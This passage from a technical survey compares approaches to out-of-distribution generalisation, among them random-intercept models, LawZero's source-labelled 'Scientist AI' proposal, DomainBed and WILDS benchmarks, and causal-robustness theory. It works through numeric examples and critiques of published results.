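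The much larger gain on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, has little to do with the environment. ICRM reached 92.0% without any context and did just as well when trained without the hospital labels. The transformer can't be the whole explanation, because the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that practice in looking for related images produces better features. However, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that all the methods tested on Camelyon17 performed similarly after proper tuning, so I would not treat the 22-point difference as evidence for context.

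Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model which adapts to its environment may use a harmful spurious correlation that predicts well there.

Later work has extended the theory and the methods. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer trained on regression tasks of varying difficulty can adapt to the difficulty of a new task at the best possible rate, even under certain distribution shifts. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) treats in-context learning as a form of domain generalisation in which an unlabelled prompt is a sample from the environment. In *Context is All You Need* (2026), Delanois, Joshi and colleagues adapt a network by adding to and rescaling its internal features, and report consistent gains for image classifiers and language models.

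### When the environment acts on the target

Invariance is impossible if the environment affects the target directly. Two hospitals may diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, so that identical lungs receive different labels. No choice of image features then has the same relation to the diagnosis in both hospitals. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) propose a random-intercept model for such cases. This is a type of mixed-effects model, which researchers commonly use for pupils grouped by school or patients grouped by clinic. *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2026) traces mixed-effects models back to the 1960s.

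For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model is

log-odds of a positive diagnosis = score(x) + γ

A neural network computes the score in the same way for every hospital. γ is a single number for each hospital, shared by all its patients and drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Training fits the network and σ together to best explain the labels. A pooled network can account for a hospital's high rate of diagnoses only through the images, so it may learn to recognise the hospital. In this model, γ can account for the high rate instead.

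At a new hospital without labelled cases, γ is unknown, so the model averages its predictions over the possible values. Suppose that γ is +1 in half of hospitals and −1 in the other half, and that a patient's score is 2. The probability of a positive diagnosis is 95% if γ is +1 and 73% if γ is −1, so the model predicts 84%. A model that ignored the variation and set γ to 0 would predict 88%. Averaging moves the probabilities closer to 50% but doesn't change which diagnosis is more likely. So this method uses environment labels only in training, and predicts from the patient's own input.

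A single added number can describe only one kind of difference between environments. With A and B, every variable has mean zero, so the model would give the same predictions as pooled training, as anchor regression does. Mixed-effects models can also let the weights vary between groups, but the version that Slavutsky and Blei test doesn't.

### What the random-intercept model minimises

Slavutsky and Blei measure error by how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones in each environment, and average it over environments drawn from the same population as the training ones. If f(X) stands for the features that a model extracts, this average error is the sum of three parts:

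- I(Y; E | X), which no predictor based on X alone can reduce.
- I(Y; X | f(X)), the information about the target that the features lose.
- The mismatch between the best prediction from those features and the model's own prediction.

I(Y; E | X) is the same quantity as in criterion 3 above. The random-intercept model loses all of this information, but a context-aware model can recover some of it if a batch of inputs helps identify the environment.

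The comparison with invariant features concerns the information that the features lose. Write f_inv for the invariant features and f_ri for those of the random-intercept model. The latter lose less if

I(Y; X | E, f_inv) − I(Y; X | E, f_ri) > I(Y; E | f_ri) − I(Y; E | f_inv)

The left side is the useful information within environments that only the invariant features discard. The right side is the additional dependence on the environment that the random-intercept features retain. Invariance therefore hurts prediction when the inputs contain a lot of predictive information tied to the environment.

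This condition concerns only average error. By this standard, features that keep the whole input are never worse than X1 alone, because they discard no information. That is correct for new environments resembling A and B, but the condition doesn't protect against E unless environments like E are common enough to affect the average.

### Tests of the random-intercept model

In a simulation with 50 training and 50 test environments, where the environment shifted the target directly, the random-intercept model had a lower average error than pooled training, IRM and a version of REx, and came close to the best possible error. It did so even though the simulation violated the model's assumption that the inputs are unrelated to γ. The model also had the lowest error when the environment changed the slope as well as the intercept, though it was further from the optimum.

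Slavutsky and Blei also built two variants of Colored MNIST, one in which colour has no effect on the label and one in which it does. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment, including those that reversed the effect of colour. The second variant can't support their conclusion that the model retains useful information about colour, because the probability of label 1 is between 0.55 and 0.95 for even digits and between 0.05 and 0.45 for odd ones, whatever the colour. The most accurate rule therefore ignores colour in every environment. The model's advantage evidently came from learning to recognise the digits better than its rivals did.

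Their largest real-data test asks whether a molecule is active in a laboratory assay. The environments are groups of molecules with the same core structure, and the test groups are new. The rivals were pooled training, IRM, REx and a method that seeks equally well-calibrated probabilities in every environment. The table shows accuracy:

| Assay | Pooled training | IRM | Best of the four rivals | Random intercept |
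|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 0.810 | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| PCBA-686979 | 0.790 | 0.721 | 0.790 | 0.828 |
| PCBA-504332 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.728 | 0.866 |
| PCBA-686978 | 0.654 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.771 |

The random-intercept model performed best on all four assays, and its probabilities were also the most accurate. Its results hardly varied between repetitions, whereas the accuracy of pooled training on the first assay had a standard deviation of 0.188.

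That stability may only mean that the model classified every molecule as inactive, which would explain why its accuracy on the second and third assays was identical to three decimal places in every repetition. Slavutsky and Blei do not report how many test molecules were active. If the share was 17.2% on the second assay, a model that gave every molecule a 17.2% chance of being active would match the accuracy of 0.828. Its Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) would be slightly better, at 0.142 compared with the reported 0.149. The rivals would then have done worse than a constant guess, and the comparison would be weak evidence about how to handle environments.

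On Camelyon17, the random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the best probabilities in hospitals left out of training. All the methods used the same small network. Nobody knows whether the hospitals in this dataset label tumours differently or only stain and scan the tissue differently. If only the staining and scanning differ, the direct effect that motivates the model is absent, and its advantage must come from something else.

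## The case for recording the source of every statement

When the data are text, the conditions that produced an example include who wrote it, where, when and for what purpose. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word from text that doesn't consistently record these conditions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a learner should treat nearly all text as evidence of what people said, and infer from it what is true. Their main subject is safety, but their argument depends on how such a learner would generalise.

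LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a model called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the paper's example, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The training target is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating prior probabilities for causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. The prior favours shorter models.

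### Facts and claims

*Contextualization* is the step that prepares this dataset. It turns raw text and data into two kinds of record:

- A *factual observation* gives a direct measurement, the output of an executed computation or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* reports that a named source said something, with the venue and date.

Anything that doesn't clearly belong to the first kind goes into the second, including the claims in scientific papers. For example, Bengio and colleagues record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This record is true even though the claim is false. Greetings, matters of taste and disputed moral claims can be recorded the same way, since people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that someone said it is.

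The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both from many measurements, so whoever writes the algorithm for contextualization, which does not exist yet, will have to decide which conclusions count as facts.

They argue that the rewriting loses no information, because one can recover an ordinary next-word prediction by asking for the probability that the text's continuation begins with a given word.

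### Truth as a latent variable

If the record contains only "source S said X", then the truth of X is a *latent variable*, which nobody observes directly and the learner has to infer from its effects. S may have said X because S noticed that it is true, or because S was mistaken, wanted to persuade someone or copied another source. A second component, the Explainer, proposes such causes, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible causes whenever someone asserts X. Otherwise the learner could explain the text entirely by facts about speakers and never practise judging the claims.

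Database researchers have used the same idea on a smaller scale. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which three websites list the cast of a Harry Potter film. One site lists three actors correctly, and another lists only the lead. An unreliable third site lists two of the actors and adds Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Rupert Grint, who was in it, also appears on only one site, so counting votes can't show which of the two belongs in the cast.

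Their model estimates how often each source asserts true facts and how often it asserts false ones. It estimates these rates from its current guesses about what is true, uses the rates to revise the guesses, and repeats. Depp's name is then doubtful, because the only site that includes him often adds false names, and a site that rarely omits anyone leaves him out. They applied the model to 48,153 claims by 879 booksellers about who wrote 1,263 books. In a sample of 100 books whose authors were checked by hand, one version of the model classified 99.5% of the possible authors correctly.

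### Ten assertions or ten copies

Suppose a claim X has a prior probability of 0.1, and a source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The prior odds are 1/9, and each independent assertion multiplies them by 0.8/0.4 = 2. A copy leaves the odds unchanged, because a copier repeats whatever the first source wrote, whether or not X is true.

| Origin of the ten texts | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of X |
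|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent assertions | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1,024/9 | 0.99 |
| Three independent assertions and seven copies | 2³ = 8 | 8/9 | 0.47 |
| One assertion and nine copies | 2 | 2/9 | 0.18 |
| Ten sources that assert X equally often whether or not it is true | 1 | 1/9 | 0.10 |

Without the sources, the data in every row are just the sentence X, which appears ten times. From these data alone, a learner has to give the same answer in all four cases. It needs a record of the sources to tell them apart.

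Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. Each repetition makes an ordinary language model more likely to say the same. With contextualized data, they argue, the repetitions teach the model about the people who make the claim, without necessarily making the claim more credible. This is right for the case in the last row. But in the first row repetition should change the learner's conclusion, so the learner must learn how each source's statements depend on the truth.

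A name, a venue and a date may not be enough to show whether sources are independent. If ten newspapers print the same agency report under ten bylines, the record lists ten sources, and the learner has to infer the copying from similar wording, dates or shared mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that no other source had the opportunity to assert X. Each source that could have asserted X but didn't multiplies the odds of X by 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. If ten sources assert X and ten others stay silent, the probability of X falls to about 0.002. Text rarely records who could have made a claim but didn't. Zhao and colleagues can treat silence as evidence against a claim because a site that lists some of a film's actors evidently had the chance to list the others.

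### Why one fact should beat many separate explanations

A learner could still explain text by a separate reason for each speaker rather than by facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually give facts a central role. They argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, and that beliefs cause statements. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain statements by many people in many contexts. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two records of who said what can both be true even if the speakers contradict each other.

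The ten assertions show how large the advantage can be. If they share one fact as a possible cause, the probability that all ten sources assert X is

0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108.

Now suppose that the sources assert X independently, at the same overall rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. The probability that all ten assert it is 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.00027. The shared fact therefore makes the agreement about 40 times more probable. A model could also fit the data perfectly by giving each source a separate reason that made its assertion certain, but this would take ten reasons, and the prior gives longer descriptions lower probability.

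However, a rumour or a textbook error can also be a common cause, and just as compact an explanation as a fact. If nine sources were certain to copy the first, the probability of ten assertions would be 0.44, another 40 times higher. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs other evidence, such as a measurement, or sources known not to have copied.

An experiment without source labels also suggests that simplicity alone does not favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models on mathematical problems, each paired with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% means no preference. The models mostly showed no preference for the correct solution when the errors followed one consistent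 false rule. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim to have shown that compression was the mechanism. These models had no latent truth variables, so the result casts doubt on one premise of the LawZero argument but doesn't test the whole proposal.

### The future has to reuse the mechanisms of the past

Bengio and colleagues also require that every future variable has the same mechanism as some past variable, so what the learner discovers about the past carries over to the future. If a newspaper asserted true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.4 last year, it will do the same next year in the same circumstances. New data can change the learner's beliefs about which mechanism is correct, but the mechanism, like the laws of physics, stays the same.

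This is an invariance assumption in which the environments are periods of time. Unlike ICP's assumption about a single target, it covers every future variable, and nobody can check it in advance.

Suppose a newspaper gets a new owner and starts to assert X with probability 0.8 whether or not X is true. If the mechanism's only input is the truth of X, the mechanism has changed and the requirement fails. After ten independent reports from such newspapers, a learner that kept using the old rates would give X a probability of 0.99, when the correct probability is still 0.1.

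The requirement can hold if the owner is also an input, so that one rule covers both periods. The learner then needs data on who owns the newspaper and past examples of similar owners. Similarly, one rule covers environments A, B and C in the running example of laboratory readings if the noise variance s counts as an input, but a learner trained on A and B still has to extrapolate to C. The requirement ensures that there is a stable rule to learn, but not that the past data are varied enough to learn it from.

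### Objections and replies

Outside mathematics and formal science, few statements have been verified as true or false. A learner could become good at judging "X is true" for measurements and computer programs without learning what it means for a claim about someone's motives. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim, so the learner gets practice in every domain. They also expect the structure of language to help, since people form new statements from familiar words. But in a domain without verified facts, training rewards a judgement about X only if it helps to explain who said what, and an incorrect judgement can do that too.

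Contextualization can also put a record in the wrong category. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks on data quality, and more uncertainty or no answer at all when the stakes are high. Their rule of treating doubtful records as claims makes sense because wrongly storing a record as a fact does more harm than wrongly storing it as a claim. In the example, a true fact stored as one source's claim has a probability of only 0.18, but more evidence can raise it. If the designers store a false claim as a fact, the learner treats it as certain, and no later evidence can correct it. However, this caution leaves fewer verified facts, which makes the previous problem worse.

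The same rule offers some protection against people who plant false text, since a planted sentence enters the data only as a claim made on a website. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt the contextualization step.

The hardest objection is that the learner's latent variable named "X is true" may stand for something else, such as "experts say X". The learner can't even distinguish true from false using assertions alone. In the example, suppose we swap the labels, so that X is true with probability 0.9 and sources assert it with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Every pattern of assertions is as probable as before, but ten assertions now count strongly against X. Zhao and colleagues warn that their model "could flip every truth" in this way and still fit the data well. They prevent this with a prior assumption that sources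 rarely assert false facts.

Bengio and colleagues rely on consistency across many uses of the same words. The variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements as well as assertions, and they expect an unintended meaning to make the model longer or fit the data worse. Verified facts would expose a complete reversal of true and false. Separating "X is true" from "experts say X" is harder because the two agree in most cases that anyone has checked. The learner would need cases in which experts were wrong and a measurement showed it.

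Bengio also treats this as a serious problem in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred rather than what a person would say. Asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of latent variables drift. He has arguments that they should not drift, but said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those of an ordinary language model.

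### Which steps are proved

Bengio and colleagues distinguish propositions and theorems, which follow deductively from their assumptions, from claims they support informally. Two of the propositions concern accuracy.

One, about overconfidence, states that with enough training the Predictor will almost never be confident about a question on which the Bayesian posterior is not. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes the main point, that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on the questions people ask it.

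The other proposition covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor classifies them as true, false or unknown in nearly the same way as the posterior would with unlimited data. Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements are not of this kind. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Neither proposition compares the Predictor with a model trained on the same text without sources, so neither shows that recording sources improves predictions in new situations.

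Two premises carry most of the argument about generalisation, and Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who builds such a system should test both where possible:

- **Facts play a central role in the best explanations.** They suggest inspecting the causes that the Explainer proposes, and checking whether the Predictor's answers about what is true and about what people say are consistent across contexts.
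- **Statements keep their intended meaning.** They suggest checking whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether they respect contradiction and entailment. They also propose asking factual questions in domains where the training data contained mostly claims.

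## The case for pooled training, and whether its benchmarks are a fair test

The methods described so far all use some record of where the examples came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether this record still helps when every method gets the same network, data and tuning effort. They found that it hardly did, which is the strongest argument for simply pooling the data.

### DomainBed

Their software, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. A learner trains on all but one of a dataset's environments and is tested on the one left out.

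The published version compares 14 algorithms, including pooled training. For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty, and used a fixed rule to choose one. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks. Except on the two MNIST datasets, every algorithm started from ResNet-50, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

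Average accuracy in unseen environments was 66.6% for pooled training, 65.4% for IRM and 67.5% for CORAL, the most accurate of the 14. CORAL pushes the features towards the same mean and covariance in every environment. No algorithm's advantage over pooled training was statistically significant. The two algorithms that adapted to unlabelled batches from the new environment, like the context-aware models described earlier, averaged 66.1% and 66.2%.

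The starting network mattered more than the algorithm. On the five datasets that used ResNet-50, replacing it with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered pooled training's accuracy by about five points, while CORAL beat pooled training by 1.3 points on the same datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on how accurate the pretrained network was on ImageNet.

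Some of the ties are built into the comparison. Most of the algorithms become pooled training, or something close to it, when their penalty is set to zero, so a search over settings can always fall back on it. The headline claim that no algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point holds under only two of the three rules for choosing settings; under the third, CORAL beat it by 1.8 points. DomainBed also tests only one kind of record, the environment label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that real problems often come with other information about how environments are related, such as place and time, which their framework does not use.

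### Shifts between real hospitals, cameras and molecules

Going from photographs to cartoons is an odd test, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that people meet in practice. Three of them give an idea of the range:

| Task | Environments | Number of environments | Examples |
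|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospitals | 5 | 455,954 |
| Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | 323 | 203,029 |
| Predict a molecule's activity in laboratory tests | Core structures | 120,084 | 437,929 |

Some of the datasets test models in new environments, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Others test models on new mixtures of familiar environments and measure performance on the group where the model does worst. In one example, a model that recognises land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

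On all ten datasets, pooled training did substantially worse under the shift than on data like its training data, and the methods that existed in 2020 did not close the gap. WILDS therefore supports the sceptics' point that the alternatives had not solved the problem, but it also shows that pooled training had not solved it either. WILDS can't show how common the problem is, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift does harm. They left out several others, on subjects such as driving scenes and restaurant reviews, because performance hardly fell.

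### Pooled training with large pretrained networks

DomainBed and WILDS are now six years old, and most recent comparisons start from much stronger networks, often CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions from the web. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports averages over the five datasets for which DomainBed used ResNet-50. Pooled training on ResNet-50 averaged 63.3% in DomainBed. In the 2025 paper, a mid-sized CLIP network reached 70.3% with no further training and 74.3% with pooled training. The paper's own method, which merges models from the source environments, reached 79.0%.

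That is a lead of 4.7 points, far larger than any in DomainBed. Other studies find smaller gains. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), using a CLIP network of the same size, reports an average over three datasets of 77.0% for pooled training and 78.1% with its own method added. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave the learner a short description of each environment, such as "a pencil sketch", which is context in the sense used here. This raised accuracy on PACS from 96.70% to 96.79%. For the largest networks, the benefit was marginal or absent, and pooled training alone reached 98.6%.

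These leads were reported by the people who proposed the methods, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the DomainBed study because such leads often disappeared when all methods were tuned equally. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports better results than pooled training on DomainBed, but it chose its settings with data from the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as a valid benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends their approach to nine methods for data that combine several kinds of input, using the same networks, data splits and selection rules for all.

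The sceptics' position has held up fairly well for ordinary image classification. A better pretrained network raises accuracy by ten points or more, while using the environment labels usually raises it by about one, occasionally more.

### Why pooling can work

Pooling can cancel an unstable correlation without environment labels if the data are varied enough. In the running example, environment F reverses the scale of the laboratory reading X2. In a pool with equal numbers from environments A and F, the covariance of X2 with Y is 2 in one half and −2 in the other, so it averages zero. The covariance of X2 with X1 also averages zero. Ordinary regression on the pool therefore gives X2 a weight of 0 and X1 a weight of 1, which is the causal predictor.

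But the balance between the environments matters. If nine examples in ten come from A, pooled training gives weights of about (0.73, 0.34). The error is then 0.56 in A and 2.28 in F, while predicting from X1 alone gives an error of 1 in both. A method that uses environment labels could give the examples from F more weight or look for a predictor that suits both environments.

Experiments on Colored MNIST agree with this. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. When colour also matched the label in the added environment, though less reliably, standard methods still failed badly in the environment where that match was reversed. Reversing the match in the added environment as well largely closed the performance gap between the worst environment and the typical one.

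Large pretraining collections probably help in a similar way. A network trained on images of cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons is less likely to rely on grass to recognize them. Pretraining also gives the network features for the shape of a cow, so in the final training it only has to learn how to use them.

The penalties can also lower accuracy. IRM's deficit in DomainBed comes almost entirely from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and pooled training scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, it was a quarter of a point behind on average. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a penalty can leave a network with a higher training error than necessary, and that this hurts it in both familiar and new environments. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. That makes sense when the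 spurious feature adds little to accuracy. On Colored MNIST, however, a network needs colour to reach the lowest training error, so this method would keep the feature that IRM is meant to remove.

Invariance learned in training may also fail to hold in new environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms made their features look the same across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In other cases, the features became more alike in all environments but worse at representing the unseen ones.

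### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

Even if pooled training can do as well as methods built on causal ideas, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that causal knowledge is necessary for robustness to a wide enough range of shifts.

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient has a disease, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It sees nothing about the patient but knows how the population has changed. We want to find out whether exposure causes the disease, and we can observe only the agent's predictions.

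1. Describe a population in which a share p of the people are exposed by force, and the rest are cured. Let q be the share of forcibly exposed people who have the disease. Then a share pq of the whole population has it.
2. An ideal agent predicts "disease" as soon as pq exceeds 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
3. Repeat this with people who are kept from exposure. If the agent now switches at p = 0.833, the share with the disease is 0.6.

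The agent's predictions therefore imply that exposure raises the share with the disease from 0.6 to 0.8. If exposure had no effect, the two switching points would be the same. Inferring the effect doesn't require looking inside the agent or knowing how it learned.

The general theorem uses the same trick with any number of variables. It assumes that:

- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its score, as when a prediction has no effect on the disease.
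- The best decision depends on how those variables are distributed, so the agent has to adapt.
- The agent does well under every *local intervention* on every variable, including ones it can't observe, and under every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing its value.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that have to work it out.

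In almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the score but not its average.

Real agents fall short of the best possible average score, and the shortfall is called *regret*. If the regret is small, one can still recover an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. In the example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between p = 0.594 and p = 0.656, so the estimate of q would be between 0.76 and 0.84. An effect smaller than that uncertainty could go unnoticed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such shifts.

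People who favour causal methods can read the theorem as support. A learner can't be robust in this sense if its data don't determine the causal model. With data from environment A alone, for example, X1 → Y and the reversed model fit equally well. Suppose a new environment fixes X1 at 2 for everybody. The average of Y is then 2 if X1 causes Y, and 0 if Y causes X1. No training method that uses only data from A can guarantee the right answer without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the prediction problem.

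The sceptics can interpret the result in their favour equally well, because it holds regardless of how the agent was trained. A network trained on pooled data that turned out to be robust in this sense would have learned the causal model along the way. Richens and Everitt suggest that training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn one, but they add that the incentive isn't sufficient, because no agent can learn a causal model that the training data do not identify.

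Neither reading settles the practical dispute, because no network in DomainBed comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires low regret under every possible intervention, and 67% accuracy in a few new environments falls far short of that. Robustness to fewer shifts requires less knowledge. In the running example, a learner can adapt to s without knowing which way the arrows point. Richens and Everitt likewise expect agents robust to a smaller set of shifts to reveal only part of the causal model.

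### Benchmarks that cannot reward the removal of spurious features

Defenders of invariance reply that most benchmarks contain few shifts of the kind their methods address. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, in which new kinds of input appear, from *correlation shift*, in which a spurious correlation from training changes or reverses. A drawing of a dog is a new kind of input, but it is still labeled "dog". In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment influences how images relate to labels. In the other six, it probably changes only the images. By the criteria of Müller and colleagues, an ideal predictor gains nothing from context in that case, so a tie on those six datasets is roughly what the theory predicts.

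*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to test whether the objection applies to a benchmark. Researchers often train many models and compare their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on new data. If the models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, the benchmark shows *accuracy on the line*. Many people welcome this pattern because it means that improving a model's accuracy on familiar data also improves its accuracy on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a benchmark with this pattern can't measure whether a model relies on spurious features.

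The running example makes the reason clear. Suppose three models train on environment A and differ in how much weight they give the laboratory reading, with the rest of the weight on X1. Their mean squared errors are:

| Weight on the reading | A (training) | B as the test | C as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causes only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.50 |

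With B as the test, the ranking is the same as in training. The relation between the reading and the disease changed, but the reading became more precise, so the models that rely on it most do best. Anyone who used B to compare methods would conclude that removing the spurious feature is a mistake. With C as the test, the ranking reverses and the causal model does best. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a fair test requires a new environment in which the non-causal correlation is either reversed, as in F, or much weaker relative to the noise, as in C.

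The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits leading datasets and finds that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few qualify as fair tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit drew on both DomainBed and WILDS. It also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of online remarks.

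The criticism is correct that a tie on these benchmarks is no evidence that removing spurious features is useless. But sceptics can reply that if most datasets from real hospitals and cameras resemble B more than C, perhaps most real shifts do too, which would make pooled training the sensible default. Restricting the comparison to the few benchmarks without accuracy on the line also selects the cases in which invariant methods have a chance to win. The benchmarks may be an acceptable sample of the world for judging average robustness, but a shift like C matters for worst-case robustness even if it is rare.

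Stanford HAI gives an example of a rare but serious failure. A network learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest tube. The tube is an excellent clue in such data, but it is missing in the patients who still need a diagnosis.

### Results where the correlation does change

On benchmarks with strong correlation shifts, some methods beat pooled training by a wide margin. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains of 38.9 points on Waterbirds (where the background misleads a bird classifier), 49.5 points on CelebA (a set of celebrity faces) and 6.6 points on Colored MNIST. The method had a small amount of unlabelled data from the new environment, so these gains are evidence for using context at test time, not for invariance alone. Most of the other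 methods in the comparison generalised poorly, and some did worse than pooled training even though they had the same data.

The amount of training data also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST. IRM reached 72.0% and pooled training 69.0% with 500 training images, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. A network given only grey images, which indicates the best result either method could be expected to reach, rose from 82.0% to 93.0%, so both methods came closer to it with more data. The paper's theory suggests that a spurious signal is easiest to remove when it is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does, and harder to remove when the shift is subtle and spread over many features, as in most of DomainBed.

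### Averages that hide failing groups

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases for which the pattern reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for subsets on which models that were more accurate in the training environments were less accurate. They found such subsets across the benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test data. On certain subsets, they report correlations of about −0.9 between the two accuracies.

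Searching thousands of images for ones that better models get wrong will always turn up some, so the subsets are convincing mainly when they have a recognisable meaning, as some do. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that on chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A hospital that picked the model with the best average would have picked a worse one for these patients.

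Averaging over environments and datasets hides differences too. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, pooled training scored an average of 51.5% over three test environments. That is close to what guessing would score, but a network with accuracies of 72%, 72% and 10% would get about the same average. In one set of results, IRM was 1.8 points behind pooled training on average across datasets. It was 13.3 points behind on DomainNet but 9.9 points ahead on Colored MNIST, so the average is a poor guide for someone with a problem like Colored MNIST.

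### Test data seen in pretraining

A test environment is hardly unseen if the pretrained network has already learned from similar data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that supervised training on ImageNet leaks information about the test environments. The leak is largest when the test environment resembles ImageNet, as ordinary photographs do, and disappears when it is very different. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but many of the usual datasets are too small for that. An earlier version of the paper recommends starting from networks trained without labels and testing each model on several environments.

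The problem is worse with CLIP, because it was trained on web data, which includes many sketches and cartoons. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments within standard benchmarks are not well separated, and concludes that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the test data appeared in pretraining. If pooled training already gets 98.6% on PACS, there is also little room to measure improvement, because another method can score at most 1.4 points higher.

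None of this is a drawback for someone who only wants to classify sketches. A network trained on millions of sketches will classify them well enough, and varied pretraining is a legitimate way to achieve that. But this does matter for conditions that the pretraining data could not include, such as images from a scanner released next year. High PACS scores are weak evidence that a network will perform well under those conditions.

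### Choosing a model without data from the new environment

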